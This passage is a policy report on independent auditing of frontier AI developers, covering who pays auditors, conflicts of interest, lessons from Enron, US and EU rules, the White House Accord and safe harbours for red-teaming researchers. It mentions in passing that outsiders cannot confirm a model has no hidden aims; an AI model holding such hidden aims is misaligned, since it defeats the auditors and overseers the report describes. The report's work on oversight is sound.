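| Invited but unpaid | METR's reviews | Choice of auditor, access | The auditor wants to be invited again, and can do only what its donors will fund |
| Paid from a pooled fund | Proposed, not yet in use for AI | Access, unless a law guarantees it | Whoever runs the fund may favour certain auditors |
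| Appointed by government | Reviews that a regulator orders | Little, if the government can compel access | Political pressure; secrecy about results |

A developer that can choose among auditors may get a misleading result even if every auditor is honest. Suppose an auditor has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If the developer hires three and publishes only the most favourable report, its chance of getting at least one clean report is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Requiring auditors to disclose every engagement would prevent this.

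*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares AI developers paying their own auditors to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another. The paper recommends paying auditors from a pooled fund. Some of the researchers work for organisations that evaluate AI, and those organisations could benefit from the fund.

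The best evidence on payment comes from a pollution experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own environmental auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) covered 473 factories. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had a second team repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show how much payment alone mattered. It would also be harder to repeat an AI auditor's judgement than a measurement of smoke.

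Evaluators who work unpaid still depend on companies for access. Kalkar and colleagues also cite a concern that evaluators and company staff often belong to the same social circles and think alike about AI risks, which no change in payment would fix.

A government can choose the auditor even if the audited company pays. Britain's financial regulator, for example, can appoint a "skilled person" to review a firm and make the firm pay. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts, and request access to the model, including its source code. But a government may have its own reasons to want a favourable result, such as helping a national champion. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of US agencies.

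### Financial auditing after Enron

Enron, an American energy company that hid its debts, collapsed in December 2001. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from auditing it and another $27 million from consulting and other work. Challenging the accounts would have put both sources of income at risk.

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. It barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and gave the job of hiring the auditor to a committee of independent directors instead of managers. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers auditors, inspects their work and can punish them. Public companies must pay fees that fund the Board.

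The same reasoning suggests that a firm that helped design a developer's safeguards shouldn't audit them, and that somebody should inspect the auditors. But companies still pay their own financial auditors, and the Board's inspectors found serious deficiencies in roughly 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023. The inspectors pick many risky audits, so the share among all audits is probably lower.

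AI auditors have no equivalent of the agreed accounting rules that financial auditors use. A financial auditor can also ask a bank to confirm a balance, but nobody outside an AI company can confirm that its model has no hidden aims. Punishing a bad auditor could be difficult too. Arthur Andersen's collapse reduced the number of giant accounting firms from five to four. Even fewer organisations can test frontier models in depth, so suspending one might leave a developer without a qualified auditor.

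### What the rules require

Kalkar and colleagues surveyed American laws and bills as of October 2026. The table adds the European rules, California's SB 53 and two federal measures.

| Rule | Status | What it requires of auditors or developers | Harms covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code of Practice | Published July 2025; the Commission can enforce the underlying law since August 2026 | Outside evaluators test the riskiest models, with exceptions | Mostly catastrophic, but also large-scale manipulation |
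| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers disclose how they use outside evaluators | Catastrophic only |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Large developers have an independent audit every year from 2028 | Catastrophic only |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Nothing compulsory; the state can approve up to five verifiers for a pilot | Whatever risks and harms the state chooses |
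| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Nothing compulsory for developers; verifiers can seek state recognition | Safety and risk in general |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | AI auditors register with the state by 2029 | Not specified |
| Federal executive order | Signed June 2026 | Developers may let the government test models before release | National security |
| White House Accord | Signed September 29, 2026 | Signatories pledge to hire an outside auditor | Mostly catastrophic |
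| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced July 2026 | Licensed verifiers assess the largest developers every six months | Catastrophic only |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Licensed verifiers audit frontier models every six months | Catastrophic only |

**The EU Code of Practice.** The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Code is a voluntary way to show compliance. Its safety chapter names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for these risks, as well as testing it themselves. There are two exceptions:

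- the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe
- the developer looked early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and could not appoint one

In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. With so few qualified evaluators, that exception could apply often. The Code also requires tests of models but does not require an audit of whether the company does what it claims.

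The Commission can now enforce these rules, but models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Meta refused to sign the Code in 2025, so it has to show compliance another way. Separate parts of the AI Act cover everyday uses such as hiring, but they let most providers assess their own compliance.

**California's SB 53** places most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a safety framework that covers their use of outside assessors. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators were involved, though they may lawfully report no outside involvement. The law defines catastrophic risk as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion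 in damage. Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million, about what Brundage and colleagues estimate one moderate audit would cost.

Illinois's SB 315 makes audits compulsory. Auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies, but according to Kalkar and colleagues, the law doesn't specify who decides which auditors qualify. The developer commissions the audit and presumably pays for it. If Illinois interprets "financially independent" as banning only shareholdings, an auditor could still earn most of its income from one developer.

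None of these three would require a developer to hire someone to check whether its chatbot discriminates or deepens users' delusions. Rules on everyday harms tend to cover a single use, as New York City's law on hiring tools does. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites that law as an example of a rule too narrow to change what employers do.

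### Federal testing before release

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary system in which the government can check advanced models for national security risks. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the order encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access before release. Earlier drafts asked for 90 days. By comparison, Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra.

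Outsiders can't judge how good the tests are, because the details were not public when officials first briefed companies. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that officials finished the rules for the reviews by the August 1 deadline but would not say whether they would publish them. Companies that the White House had not briefed would have to decide whether to take part without knowing the terms. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocacy organisations asked the president in September to release the rules. Some test details must stay secret, but officials could publish the criteria for a satisfactory result without revealing the questions.

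Two proposals in Congress would add compulsory assessments. The discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, license the verifiers. It would also override some state AI laws. The FRONTIER AI Act would have the Department of Commerce license the verifiers.

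Assessing six large developers twice a year would take six full-time staff if each of the 12 assessments took six person-months, as METR's study of research speed at Anthropic did. Assessing every catastrophic risk would take far more people, because METR's study answered only one main question.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term the Trump administration now uses for AI, is a two-page pledge signed by the heads or presidents of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers:

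1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended access to computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

This is close to the structure banks use, but it is a voluntary pledge that creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up one of its terms as "police yourselves".

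Each signatory will form its internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for its controls and aim to hold a board committee review. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

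These dates are in an awkward order. A company could hire its auditor a month before it has standards for the auditor to apply, and the board committee could meet before the auditor has found anything. Anthropic and OpenAI might also count the evaluators they already host, even though those evaluators have narrower assignments than the Accord describes.

The Accord doesn't define a qualified auditor, independence or a conflict of interest either. In *Schellman CEO*, a Fortune opinion article, Desai (2026) argues that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai's example is a firm that helped design a developer's controls and then accepts a narrow assignment to review them, which the Accord doesn't forbid. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the point about missing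 definitions is correct.

### Accreditation, clearinghouses and verifiers

Several proposals address these gaps. AVERI, the non-profit that published the four assurance levels described earlier, wants AI auditors to be accredited and an overseer to check their work. This would adapt the Enron reforms on auditor competence, but an accredited auditor could still depend on one client.

The Federation of American Scientists also proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. Companies that join could no longer pick the most lenient auditor, but those that expect a bad result have the most reason not to join.

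Kalkar and colleagues propose requiring AI developers to pay for audits. Their plan builds on independent verification organisations, which are licensed bodies of experts that check whether an AI system meets stated requirements. One institution would decide which organisations qualify, and a separately governed fund would collect fees from developers, assign the work and pay for it. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeat tests that neither the developers nor the original verifier could veto. A third body would settle disputes over access.

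Kalkar and colleagues took parts of this design from existing institutions, some of which have weaknesses that an AI fund would need to avoid. Meta put an initial $130 million into a trust for the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about users' posts. Meta can't take that money back, but the Board relies on the company for further funding. A legal duty to pay would remove that dependence.

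The plan also tries to stop companies from benefiting when they withhold evidence. Verifiers would list in advance the evidence they need, and could conclude that what they received was insufficient. This matters for everyday harms because the organization using a model often can't supply what an auditor needs. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on an outside developer for data about its automated system and could not give the state's auditor complete and timely records.

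The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside testing organisations, takes a more modest approach. It sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence, its access and what it may publish, which evaluators could insist on now without a new law. To avoid conflicts of interest, Kalkar and colleagues recommend that nobody assess a company in which they or a close relative directly hold shares. Minimum conditions would work best if every evaluator refused worse terms, since a company could otherwise hire one that accepted them.

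### Researchers whom nobody invited

All these plans concern appointed auditors. *Gender Shades* tested companies' systems without an invitation and found large differences in error rates. Researchers who audit a chatbot uninvited may break its terms of use, which often forbid attempts to get around safeguards. The company could close their accounts or sue them.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed two protections for researchers. Under a legal safe harbour, companies would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. Under a technical safe harbour, companies would not suspend those researchers' accounts, and an independent party would help decide who qualifies. The technical protection is important because a company can end a study by closing an account, without going to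 court.

US law gives researchers partial protection. Since 2022 the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. In 2020 a federal judge found that researchers would not violate that law merely by breaking websites' terms to test for discrimination. Neither the policy nor the ruling stops a company from suing for breach of contract. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a copyright exemption for researchers who bypass safeguards to test AI for bias and other harms, partly because it thought copyright law was not the main obstacle.

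The EU Code of Practice requires signatories to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, including versions with the fewest safeguards. Signatories also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators for testing or publishing, provided the evaluators protect user data, avoid disrupting the service and follow the company's disclosure procedure. But companies set the criteria for access, and the access is meant for assessing systemic risks, so someone testing whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice in Polish than in English would probably not be covered.

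### Objections to compulsory audits

Critics argue that laws are starting to require audits before the science can support them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) acknowledges that it is still notoriously difficult to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want. Kalkar and colleagues reply that the rules can start with what an overseer can already check, such as expertise and record-keeping, and add approved methods as researchers validate them. This is persuasive for claims that auditors can check with existing methods, such as whether a company's filters skip its contractors' conversations. It is less persuasive for claims about hidden aims, because a law that demanded a pass or fail would force auditors to guess.

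Audits may also protect companies more than the public. Connecticut's pilot lets verified companies use their verification as supporting evidence in civil cases. An injured user might then have to overcome a favourable report that never examined the relevant harm. Supporters of such benefits can answer that companies need a reason to volunteer. A court could give the report weight only for the version, use and risk that the verifier tested. Kalkar and colleagues think all findings should be limited in this way. The Great American AI Act draft would also protect verifiers from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. That might encourage more organisations to enter the field, but it would give them less reason to be careful.

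The third objection is cost. Brundage and colleagues' cheapest audit would cost $300,000, which is 0.06% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $500 million but 15% for one that earns $2 million. Desai warns that smaller firms could be shut out. Size thresholds like California's avoid this, and a pooled fund could charge on a sliding scale. But a revenue threshold would exempt a small company whose companion app harms its users. Kalkar and colleagues would instead base the requirement on how a model is used, so the same model might need outside verification to screen job applicants but not to draft emails. This would cover more everyday harms but require many more auditors than the catastrophic-risk laws do.
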